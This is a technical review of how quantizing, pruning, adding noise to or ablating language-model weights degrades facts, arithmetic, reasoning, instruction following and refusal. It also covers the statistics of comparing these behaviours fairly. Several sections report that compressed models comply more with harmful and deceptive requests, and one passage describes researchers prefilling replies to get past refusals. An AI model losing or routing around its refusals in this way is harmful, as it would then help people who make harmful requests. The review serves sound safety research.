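# Which learned behaviours break first when model weights are degraded

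## What does it mean to degrade a model's weights?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a *token*). What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can change them after training. Companies and hobbyists store each number less precisely or delete some of the numbers to make models smaller and cheaper to run. Researchers also change weights to find out what stops working. Some abilities may fail before others, so a damaged model might still name capital cities after it has lost the ability to multiply. This report covers which abilities fail first under each kind of damage, and what we can infer from that order about how a network carries them out.

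Compression is common because the files are large. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, takes up roughly 15 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) shrank it by 69% with a popular 4-bit format. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is 758 gigabytes. The university published 23 rounded versions of the family alongside the originals, so some users will only ever run a degraded copy.

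### How training fills the weights

Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. According to *K2-Horizon*, this stage gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

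Next, instruction tuning trains the model to produce good replies by showing it examples paired with requests. *Instella* (2025), a small open model, used 2.3 million such pairs. Safety training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one method, in which the model answers each harmful prompt several times and a second model labels the answers. If the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two form a training pair. Training makes the refusal more likely and the unsafe answer less likely. The method also needs short harmless requests, because otherwise nearly every short request in the safety data would be paired with a refusal.

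The later stages of training use much less data and time than pretraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for their open models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for everything after the base model, less than one per cent as much. For the larger Olmo 3 model, base training took about 47 days and the later stages about nine. This difference does not show that instruction following and refusal will break first, because a token count does not measure how far the weights moved. The stages also overlap, since Ettinger and colleagues mixed instruction examples and worked reasoning into the last part of base training.

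Six behaviours recur in the experiments. The prompts below are illustrations.

| Behaviour | Example prompt | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | What is the capital of Mongolia? | Ulaanbaatar |
| Arithmetic | What is 47 × 36? | 1,692 |
| Reasoning | A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05, with one 20-minute stop. How long was it moving? | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Instruction following | Name three rivers on one line, in lower case, without commas. | Any three rivers, in that form |
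| Refusal | Write a fake bank email that will trick people into sending me their passwords. | The model declines |
| Situational awareness | Are you a person or a language model, and is this a test? | An answer that fits the facts |

Studies of compression often report none of these and give *perplexity* instead, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to damage. This report uses it to show how much harm each method does overall, though it cannot show which behaviour suffered.

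### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A weight stored in *b* bits can take only 2^b values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces those values evenly across the range of a group of weights and moves each weight to the closest one. With a step *s* and an offset *μ*, it stores each weight *w* as the integer q = round((w − μ)/s), and the model runs on ŵ = s·q + μ instead of *w*.

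If a group of weights runs from −0.07 to 0.08, four bits give 16 values, which divide that range into 15 steps of 0.01. Rounding moves a weight of 0.0137 to 0.01 and a weight of 0.004 to zero. No weight moves by more than 0.005, and if all errors within that limit are equally likely, the typical error (the root mean square) is the step divided by √12, or about 0.003. Eight bits give 255 steps of about 0.0006, and the typical error falls to about 0.0002. In general, according to Kurt, the variance of the error is roughly step²/12, so one extra bit cuts the variance to about a quarter and the typical error to about half.

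The error also depends on how the weights are grouped. Suppose a single weight of 0.53 joins the group above. The span becomes 0.60, the 4-bit steps widen to 0.04, and the typical error in every other weight rises to about 0.012, four times what it was. Smaller groups limit this added error to fewer weights, but they require storing more step sizes and offsets.

Round-to-nearest treats each weight alone. Better methods use *calibration data*, a sample of text that they run through the model to see which weights matter. GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced, works one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its incoming numbers, the *activations*, by a table of weights W and adds up the products. GPTQ records the activations X that the calibration text produces and looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to the original, which means making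 ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. It rounds one column of the table, then shifts all the weights it has not yet rounded so as to cancel the error, then rounds the next column. For a weight w_q the shift is

δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q, with H = 2XXᵀ.

The matrix H measures how strongly the inputs rise and fall together. If two inputs are nearly always equal and rounding raises the weight on one by 0.004, lowering the weight on the other by 0.004 cancels the error whenever the inputs are equal. On text unlike the calibration sample, the inputs may differ, so the error can return.

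The number of bits is a poor measure of how much a model has been degraded, because the damage also depends on the compression method. Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, drawn at random from C4, a collection of web pages. OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, had a perplexity of 8.34 before compression. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest raised it to 10.54 and GPTQ to 8.37. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest destroyed the model, raising perplexity to about 7,300, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.68.

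AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects important weights before rounding. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) first tested which weights to protect. They rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54, then repeated the rounding with one per cent of the weight channels (the weights that share an input) left at full precision. Perplexity barely improved, to 22.37, when they chose the channels with the largest weights, but fell to 11.39 when they chose those that received the largest activations.

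Mixing precisions slows hardware down, so AWQ gets the same benefit by scaling. It multiplies the weights in an important channel by a factor such as 2 before rounding and divides the incoming activation by the same factor. In exact arithmetic this leaves the output unchanged, but it also divides the rounding error on that channel by that factor, provided that the larger weights do not widen the group's steps. On the same model, Lin and colleagues found that doubling the top one per cent of channels gave a perplexity of 11.92, while multiplying them by 4 gave 12.36 because the wider steps increased the rounding error in the unprotected channels. AWQ therefore searches for the best factor for each channel. It needs only the average size of the activations from its calibration text, and Lin and colleagues argue that this makes it less likely than GPTQ to overfit that text.

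People who run models on their own computers mostly meet quantization in the form of GGUF, the file format of a program called llama.cpp. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, counted 177,691 GGUF models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026. They sort the formats into three families:

- The older formats, such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, round blocks of 32 weights, each with its own step. Some variants, such as Q4_1, add an offset.
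- The K-quants, such as Q4_K_M, gather 256 weights into a larger block, split it into smaller ones, and round the steps themselves to save space.
- The I-quants replace a small set of weights, usually eight, with the closest entry in a fixed list of patterns.

In a name like Q4_K_M, the digit gives the approximate number of bits and the last letter gives the variant: small, medium or large. The variant can matter a good deal. In Kurt's tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity was 7.81 with the large 3-bit variant, Q3_K_L, and 8.96 with the small one, Q3_K_S, compared with 7.32 at 16 bits, 7.33 with Q8_0 and 7.56 with Q4_K_M. All these formats keep selected parts of the model at higher precision. They can work without calibration data, although Levine and colleagues note that llama.cpp's tools have adopted techniques from GPTQ and AWQ.

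### Deleting weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and the fraction set to zero is called the *sparsity*. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, because small weights usually contribute little to the output. But a weight's contribution also depends on the size of its input, which magnitude pruning ignores. For example, a weight of 0.02 on an input of 50 contributes 1.0 to the output, while a weight of 0.08 on an input of 2 contributes only 0.16. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.02 weight first, even though it contributes more.

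This mistake does serious damage in large language models, because a few of their activations are enormous. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found in *SparseGPT* that magnitude pruning preserved the accuracy of OPT-175B only up to 10% sparsity and ruined the model beyond 30%. Their method, SparseGPT, reached 60% with little loss. It estimates the harm of removing a weight w_m as w_m²/[H⁻¹]_mm, deletes the weights with the lowest estimates, and adjusts the remaining weights by much the same rule as GPTQ, so that weights on related inputs compensate for the deleted ones.

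Wanda, the method in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), doesn't change the weights it keeps. It scores each weight as |W_ij|·‖X_j‖₂, the size of the weight times the overall size of its input across the calibration text, and removes the lowest-scoring weights separately for each output of a layer. In the example above, it would keep the 0.02 and delete the 0.08. Sun and colleagues calibrated Wanda and SparseGPT on the same 128 passages from C4 and measured average accuracy on seven tasks at 50% sparsity. LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, fell from 60.0% to 46.9% under magnitude pruning, 54.9% under SparseGPT and 54.2% under Wanda. Larger models tolerate pruning better, at least on these tasks. Wanda lowered the 65-billion-weight version's accuracy only from 67.0% to 66.7%.

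Sparsity, like bit count, is an unreliable measure of dose. Some graphics chips run faster if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern known as 2:4. This is still 50% sparsity, but the pattern restricts which weights can be deleted, and LLaMA-7B's score under Wanda dropped further, to 48.5%.

### Noise and ablation

Compression saves memory, but experimenters add weight noise purely as a probe. They replace each weight w with w + ε, where ε is a random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They can increase σ, and so the amount of noise, continuously, whereas the number of bits in a compressed format changes in whole steps, such as from four to three. The same σ can overwhelm a layer of small weights and hardly affect a layer of large ones, so scaling σ to the spread of the weights in each layer does a different kind of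 harm from using a fixed σ.

Adding noise to weights is similar to rounding them, but not equivalent. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.003 matches the typical error of 4-bit rounding in the worked example above, which was about 0.003. But rounding never moved a weight by more than 0.005, while the noise moves about one weight in ten further than that. Rounding also produces the same damaged model every time, whereas noise produces a different one with each draw, so an experimenter can repeat the test to see how much of a result was due to chance.

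Ablation removes something chosen in advance, which can be a single weight, a unit, a whole component, or a *direction*, meaning a particular pattern across many activations. If the unit vector r describes the pattern, replacing a layer's weights W with (I − rrᵀ)W deletes that pattern from the layer's output and leaves the rest intact. Researchers then test what the model can no longer do. Sun and colleagues recount an early case in models with more than roughly six billion weights. A handful of activation features in these models are about 100 times larger than the rest, and setting them to zero while the model runs makes it much worse at predicting text. Editing is similar to ablation, but it changes chosen weights to new values instead of deleting them.

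These methods differ in where their damage lands.

| Damage | Calibration data | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | No | Evenly, on every weight |
| Round-to-nearest | No | On nearly every weight, more heavily in groups with a wide range |
| GGUF formats | Optional | On most weights; selected parts keep higher precision |
| GPTQ | Yes | On nearly every weight, arranged so that errors cancel on text like the sample |
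| AWQ | Yes | Mainly on channels with small activations |
| Magnitude pruning | No | On the smallest weights |
| SparseGPT, Wanda | Yes | On weights that matter least for text like the sample |
| Ablation, editing | Varies | Only on the chosen target |

Experimenters usually have a hypothesis about where a behaviour resides when they ablate a direction, but not when they add noise. Calibrated methods are harder to classify because they aren't aimed at a behaviour, yet they favour some weights over others depending on the calibration sample. Random web pages seldom show an assistant declining a harmful request, so methods calibrated on them may well preserve general prediction better than refusal. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found compressed models that refused less often while their quality scores held steady, though calibration may not have been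 the reason.

### Where the question came from

Pruning is older than language models. Sun and colleagues trace their score for choosing which weights to prune to Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 method that estimates which weights a network can lose with the least harm. For decades researchers judged such methods mainly by overall accuracy, and by that standard compression seemed to do almost no damage.

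In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked whether the small loss in accuracy was spread evenly across classes. They worked with image classifiers, including one for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to distinguish the effect of compression from ordinary variation between training runs. Then they tested whether accuracy in each class had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

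At 50% sparsity, overall accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly more or less than the average. At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes differed from the average in this way. Some classes gained relative to the rest, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. Hooker and colleagues used the usual 5% threshold for significance, which would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance alone. Chance could therefore explain the 58 classes they found after mild rounding to 16 bits, but not the 637 at 90% sparsity.

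They also identified the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the intact ones. At 90% sparsity, these made up about a tenth of the test set. They were hard even for an intact network, which classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Some had no clear right answer. When 85 people looked over a sample of 1,230 images, they judged that 59% of the affected ones showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%.

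In tests by Hooker and colleagues, pruning at 30% sparsity and the harshest 8-bit rounding both left overall accuracy at 76.46%, but the pruning disturbed 68 classes and the rounding 119. They concluded that pruning is more uneven in its effects than rounding because their harshest pruning disturbed 637 classes, but that pruning and the rounding did very different amounts of damage overall. The pruned networks also kept training during pruning, which gave them a chance to recover that the rounded networks never had.

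## How can the fragility of two behaviours be compared fairly?

Unequal doses undermined Hooker and colleagues' comparison of pruning with rounding. Comparing two behaviours raises another problem, because each has its own test and scale. A ten-point drop in refusals may be a larger or smaller loss than a ten-point drop in arithmetic.

A dose-response curve partly solves this problem. The experimenter damages one model in one way, increases the damage in steps, and tests every behaviour on the same damaged copy at each step. Plotting a behaviour's score against the amount of damage, or dose, gives its curve. Behaviour A breaks before behaviour B if A's score falls below a fixed fraction of its undamaged level, such as half, at a smaller dose than B's does. An imprecise measure of dose matters less here because both behaviours are tested under exactly the same damage.

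The experimenter should fix in advance the fraction of its original score below which a behaviour counts as broken, because curves can cross. Suppose A keeps 85%, 70% and 55% of its score at mild, medium and heavy doses, while B keeps 98%, 90% and 5%. A is the first to fall below 80%, but B is the first to fall below half. Most compression studies test only two or three formats. Those few points on each curve can show which behaviour has lost more at a given dose, but often not the dose at which either one breaks.

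### Floors and all-or-nothing scores

A model that has lost an ability entirely doesn't always score zero. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. Let s be the damaged model's score, s₀ the undamaged model's score and c the score that guessing would give. The share of the ability that survives is

R = (s − c) / (s₀ − c),

which is 1 for an undamaged model and 0 for one that guesses.

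Suppose damage lowers a model's score from 45% to 35% on a four-option knowledge test and from 60% to 40% on an arithmetic test with open answers. The model keeps 78% of its raw knowledge score and 67% of its raw arithmetic score. Correcting for guessing reverses the order. Random guessing would score 25% on the knowledge test, so the model keeps only (35 − 25)/(45 − 25), or 50%, of its knowledge score above chance. It still keeps 67% in arithmetic, because guessing rarely produces a correct open answer.

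Corrections like this are common when tests have different chance scores. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses (s − c)/(1 − c) because its questions have different numbers of options. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a study of quantized models, also corrects for chance, since guessing scores one-third on some of its question formats and one-half on another. R is the damaged model's corrected score divided by the intact model's.

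Correcting for chance gives unreliable results when the intact model barely beats chance. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the model's score from 31.0% to 25.9%, so it kept 83% of its raw score but only about 15% of the part above chance. GPQA's main set has only 448 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about two points, so the true share that survived above chance could be anything from nothing to well over half. A fair comparison needs tests on which the intact model scores far above chance.

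Some tests also exaggerate fragility by giving credit only when every part of an answer is right. If a model gets each of k parts right independently with probability s, it gets them all right with probability s^k (*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, 2026). If damage lowers s from 0.98 to 0.95, the model keeps 97% of its original score on one-part questions but only 73% on ten-part questions, where its score falls from 82% to 60%. The longer task seems to break first, although the model has become only slightly less reliable on each part. Pass-or-fail scoring can also create apparent basins, regions where the score hardly changes, that disappear under graded scoring. But sharp drops aren't always caused by the scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that sharp transitions during training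 have also been seen in continuous measures and in models' internal activity.

### How much can 300 questions show?

Agnihotri and colleagues ran their main comparison on the larger Qwen3-4B. They tested it at 16 bits and in three compressed versions: INT8, AWQ and INT4. The INT4 version used plain rounding to 4 bits in groups of 128 weights. Each test had 300 items.

Agnihotri and colleagues first used multiple-choice tests, taking the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. At INT4, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 67.3% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, from 49.7% to 44.7% on ARC, a science test, from 68.2% to 62.9% on moral judgement, and from 42.0% to 39.0% on a test of social bias. Truthfulness barely changed, going from 51.5% to 51.9%. They found no clear sign in these results that alignment suffered more than general ability. They counted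 GPQA, which fell from 37.3% to 35.7%, among the stable tests, but it looks stable partly because it started closer to chance and had fewer points to lose. GPQA lost fewer points than MMLU, but it kept 87% of its above-chance score, while MMLU kept 91%.

The results looked more uneven when the model wrote its own answers and a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged them. The tests covered explicit instructions (InFoBench), ordinary requests from real users (WildChat), requests to deceive (DeceptionBench) and harmful requests (SORRY-Bench).

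| Share of requests | 16 bits | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 | Change at INT4, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% | 0.3 |
| Ordinary requests met | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% | 2.1 |
| Deceptive requests complied with | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% | 2.7 |
| Harmful requests complied with | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 1.4 |

Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that safeguards degrade while instruction following largely survives, a pattern they call jagged robustness. They suggest that performance declines most on subtle tasks, since DeceptionBench is often morally ambiguous and WildChat prompts are vague, whereas InFoBench gives exact instructions. That may be right, but the tests also differ in many other ways. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once and reported no confidence intervals, which they acknowledge makes close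 results hard to tell from noise.

The last column of the table is a rough check on that noise. If two samples of n items are independent, the difference between their rates p₁ and p₂ has a standard error of √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]. For harmful requests this is 3.05 points, so the rise of 4.3 points is 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The rise of 11 points on deceptive requests is 2.7 standard errors. If compression had no effect, the probability of at least one change that large among the table's twelve comparisons would be at most about 8%.

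It is harder to tell whether one behaviour broke before another, because that depends on the gap between two changes, each with its own error. Refusals of deceptive requests fell ten points more than instruction following did, with a standard error of 5.1, so the gap is about two standard errors. For refusals of harmful requests, the gap is 3.3 points, with a standard error of 4.3. Refusals of deceptive requests fell only 2.7 points more than ordinary usefulness did, with a standard error of 5.7. The INT4 model probably became more willing to deceive, but we can't conclude from these numbers that it lost its safeguards before its general usefulness.

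This calculation is too cautious in one respect, because both versions of the model answered the same prompts. Hard prompts are hard for both, so much of the variation cancels when we compare them item by item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon use McNemar's test, which ignores every item on which the two versions score alike. If b items changed in one direction and c in the other, the shift in standard errors is approximately

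z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the samples as independent overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 when accuracy is near 50% and one answer in ten changes.

For harmful requests, compliance rose from 44 of the 300 prompts to 57, so b − c is 13. If 23 prompts went from refusal to compliance and 10 went the other way, z is 2.3, but if those counts were 38 and 25, z is 1.6. Both cases fit the published percentages, so the results for each prompt are needed to determine z.

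### When nonsense counts as compliance

In the same study, the effect was much larger on Qwen3-1.7B. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% at 16 bits to 77.6% at INT4 on 450 SORRY-Bench prompts. The model's other abilities also declined, so the rise in compliance can't be read on its own as a collapse of safety training. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, and its replies to the harmful requests were often broken. When asked for an insult, for example, it gave a circular reply about "insinuations".

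Agnihotri and colleagues marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. Rounding to INT4 raised the share of incoherent replies to the SORRY-Bench prompts from 3% to 42%. Since 77.6% of the INT4 replies were marked "fulfilled", at least 19.6% of all replies must have been both fulfilled and incoherent. Coherent compliance was therefore between 36% and 58% at INT4, compared with 54% to 57% before rounding, so it may even have fallen.

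Refusals may have weakened as well. At least 61% of the coherent replies at INT4 counted as fulfilling the request, compared with at most 58.5% at 16 bits. But the gap is small, and the prompts that still drew a coherent reply may not be typical of the rest. The repetition check also misses nonsense that doesn't repeat itself, and it can flag a harmful answer that merely rambles.

Refusal has no fixed chance level, unlike a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%. A model that produces only gibberish will be scored as never refusing if the scorer searches for phrases such as "I cannot", but as never complying if the scorer requires useful content. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that phrase matching and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, both counted nonsensical replies as successful attacks. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard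 set of harmful requests, did not, because its instructions exclude irrelevant output.

One remedy is to score coherence separately, as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) does for pruned models. A judge rated, from 0 to 1, how coherent their harmful replies, explanations and trivia answers were. Refusals can also hide what a model can still do. Some of the pruned models refused almost everything that touched on harm, even requests to explain why something was harmful, so the researchers got around the refusals by writing the start of each reply themselves.

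The form of the test can mislead in a similar way. At INT4, Qwen3-1.7B lost only 2.6 points on social bias and 4.3 on moral judgement, but in those tests it ranked fixed answers and so couldn't fall into a loop. It dropped from 42.6% to 23.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it wrote out its answers. Comparing a ranked knowledge test with a written refusal test would therefore make knowledge look sturdier even if compression had harmed both equally.

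### Stable averages can hide changed answers

A behaviour can change even when its score hardly moves. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) defines *correctness agreement* as the share of all questions that both the original and the quantized model answer correctly. If both models have accuracy α, agreement can be anywhere from the larger of 0 and 2α − 1 up to α. Two models that each score 60% could both be right on as many as 60% of the questions or as few as 20%.

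Vicuna-7B, an older open model, scored 52% on Winogrande both before rounding and in the 6-bit Q6_K format, but the two versions were both correct on only 29.4% of the questions. Another 22.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong, and 22.6% changed from wrong to right. Winogrande asks which of two nouns a sentence refers to, so guessing earns 50%, and two models answering at random with 52% accuracy would both be correct on 27% of the questions. Vicuna could hardly do the task even before rounding, which explains most of the changes. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, 2.1% of Mistral-7B's answers changed from right to wrong in the Q6_K version, and 4.0% changed from wrong to right.

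Rababah and colleagues count every question outside the 68.2% agreement on ARC as a flip, which gives a flip rate of 31.8%. But that figure includes questions that both versions got wrong, and the real rate was 15.4%. Some of the change may not come from rounding. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 81.1% to 64.2% on ARC at 8 bits, and its perplexity rose from 6.45 to 8.12, but Kurt found almost no change in perplexity with the same Q8_0 format on the instruction-tuned version of that model. Rababah and colleagues probably scored the original models under different conditions from the rounded ones.

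Gains and losses often cancel because most of the answers that change are uncertain ones. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), 4-bit rounding changed 5.0% of Llama-2-70B's correct answers on MMLU but 13.2% of its wrong ones. The gap between the model's first and second choices was wider when it was right, so a small disturbance was less likely to swap them. Some of the wrong answers that changed became correct by chance.

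Even an undamaged model changes some answers from one run to the next. Kübler and colleagues reran an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different software and hardware, and 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores flipped. In a 4-bit version, 12.6% flipped and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. In an 8-bit version, 8.7% flipped with no detectable loss of accuracy, so a high flip rate doesn't by itself mean that the model got worse. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, ran similar checks on two models that choose from fixed options. Restarting the models or changing the software or batch size altered at most 0.92% of decisions, while 4-bit rounding altered 3.5% to 5.8%. In one 4-bit model, 436 of 31,275 answers got worse, but the total number of correct answers changed by only six.

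*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) checks its tests by first comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then applying known doses of harmful fine-tuning. It also states the smallest shift the tests can detect. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall score did not move even though two of the traits shifted clearly. The paper used only further training to damage the model, but the design would work equally well for rounding the weights or adding noise to them.

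### Losing one behaviour or losing the model

A behaviour can only break first if the rest of the model still works. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of quantized models to test whether 2-bit failure is just a more severe form of 4-bit failure. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and tested it on simple facts, such as a country's capital. At 4 bits, the model failed on 2,116 of the 7,777 facts it had previously recalled correctly, but the correct answer usually stayed among its top five candidates. At 2 bits, the correct answer fell thousands of places in the ranking, and the model mostly produced words like "the".

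Zhou and colleagues read each layer's activity as if it were the final output. At 4 bits, the correct answer still emerged in the middle and late layers, but more weakly, which they call *signal degradation*. Copying the intact model's activations into an early layer, at the last token of the fact's subject, often restored the answer. At 2 bits, the answer never emerged, and the same copying had no effect because the later layers could no longer use the activations. Zhou and colleagues call this *computation collapse*. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits, with the rest left intact, cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that had survived 4-bit rounding.

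The two failures also respond differently to repair. Without retraining, Zhou and colleagues kept the most sensitive weights at higher precision and amplified the output of the most confident layer. Across four models, this recovered 64% to 81% of the facts lost at 4 bits, with a different amplification factor for each model. Similar repairs did not help the 2-bit models. The detailed evidence covers only factual recall under weight rounding, so reasoning or refusal might fail in other ways.

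An experiment on which behaviours break first has to use doses at which the model still writes coherently and does other tasks well, because after computation collapse every behaviour is at its floor. Bit width doesn't identify those doses, and Zhou and colleagues stress that neither type of failure belongs to a particular bit width. At INT4, Qwen3-4B still followed instructions while Qwen3-1.7B often fell into loops, so the larger model is better for testing whether refusals are lost selectively.

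An apparent collapse can also come from the software used to run the model. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B in a 4-bit format in vLLM, a popular program for this, its score fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. A spot check of the same weights in another program showed a much smaller drop, and they suspect a bug in vLLM.

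## Among task skills, do facts, arithmetic or reasoning fail first?

When pruned, a language model usually loses facts before the ability to use information in the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues demonstrated this clearly in an early study, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023). Most tests draw on both abilities, so they assembled a series of tests in which the source of the answer shifts from the weights to the prompt.

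In the closed-book tests, the prompt contains only a question, such as who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the model has to recall the answer. In the open-book tests, a passage in the prompt names the author, Jack Higgins, though the model could ignore the passage and answer from memory. The overriding tests prevent this by putting a made-up answer in the passage and counting only that answer as correct. In the rule-learning tests, the prompt lists 32 rows of four whole numbers, each with a label that follows a hidden rule, and the model labels a new row. Each prompt uses a new random rule, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

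Jin and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. For each test, they looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original level.

| Test | Where the answer comes from | Highest sparsity within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | Weights | 30% (TriviaQA), 40% (WebQuestions) |
| Open-book questions | Prompt or weights | 50% (TriviaQA), 60% (NaturalQuestions) |
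| Overriding answers | Prompt | 70% |
| Rule learning | Prompt | 60% to 70% |

The order was the same with another pruning method and another model family, though most of the limits were lower. With Wanda, the models tolerated 30% sparsity on closed-book TriviaQA, 40% on the open-book version and 50% on the simplest rule-learning test. For two versions of Pythia-12B, the corresponding limits were 20%, 30% and 50%. Smaller models that had never been pruned showed a similar pattern. Replacing OPT-30B with OPT-13B lowered the closed-book score by more than 5%, while a model with only 6.7 billion weights could replace OPT-30B on the open-book tests.

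The gap between closed-book and open-book questions is the firmest part of this result, because guessing scores almost nothing on either. Rule learning is harder to judge. Two of its three tests have only two labels, so guessing scores 50%. A fall from 70% to 66.5% is therefore within the 5% limit but removes 17.5% of the score above chance. When Jin and colleagues used a harder test with rows of eight numbers, the models stayed within the limit up to 80% sparsity. But at that sparsity LLaMA-13B's perplexity had risen from 6.6 to 59.9, so the models probably had little skill on the harder test to begin with.

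The 70% limit for overriding answers may also overstate how much pruning this skill can withstand. A model that can no longer recall the true answer is less likely to give it instead of the made-up one, and pruning raised OPT-30B's score on this test by up to 9.7%.

Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing more independent facts takes proportionally more weights, whereas a small set of weights could be enough to learn from examples in any prompt. They also separately pruned LLaMA-13B's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while both removals harmed rule learning about equally. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers store facts, but LLaMA's feed-forward layers hold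 about twice as many weights as its attention layers, so removing the same percentage deletes about twice as many weights.

### Finding weights that few inputs use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested arithmetic, which Jin and colleagues did not. Merullo's team used an edit that removes the parts of a layer that matter least on average, as measured by the curvature of the loss (the model's prediction error).

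Training moves the weights to a point where the loss is low. Moving them a small distance t from there in a direction v raises the loss by about ½t²·vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Even a small change does harm when vᵀHv, the curvature in that direction, is high, but the weights can move some way with almost no increase in loss when it is near zero.

Computing H directly is impractical. A layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights has a million weights, so its H has a trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) estimates it from two much smaller tables. For each token, it records the activations a that enter the layer and the gradient g, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in each of the layer's outputs. It then averages their products over many tokens:

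A = E[aaᵀ], G = E[ggᵀ], and H ≈ G ⊗ A.

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. In the example, A and G have a million entries each. The shortcut treats activations and gradients as if they varied independently.

Merullo and colleagues collected these averages from about 20 million tokens of the kind of text used to train OLMo-2 7B, an open model. They then edited each chosen table of weights W in four steps.

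1. They found the main input patterns v_j (the eigenvectors of A) and output patterns u_i (the eigenvectors of G). Each has an eigenvalue, μ_j or λ_i, that measures its strength.
2. They rewrote W as a sum of components C_ij·u_i·v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j. Each component responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern.
3. They ranked the components by estimated curvature, λ_i·μ_j.
4. They kept the highest-ranked components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

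Suppose the output patterns have strengths 8 and 1 and the input patterns 5 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 40, 8, 5 and 1. The largest accounts for 74% of the total, so the edit would keep it and delete the other three.

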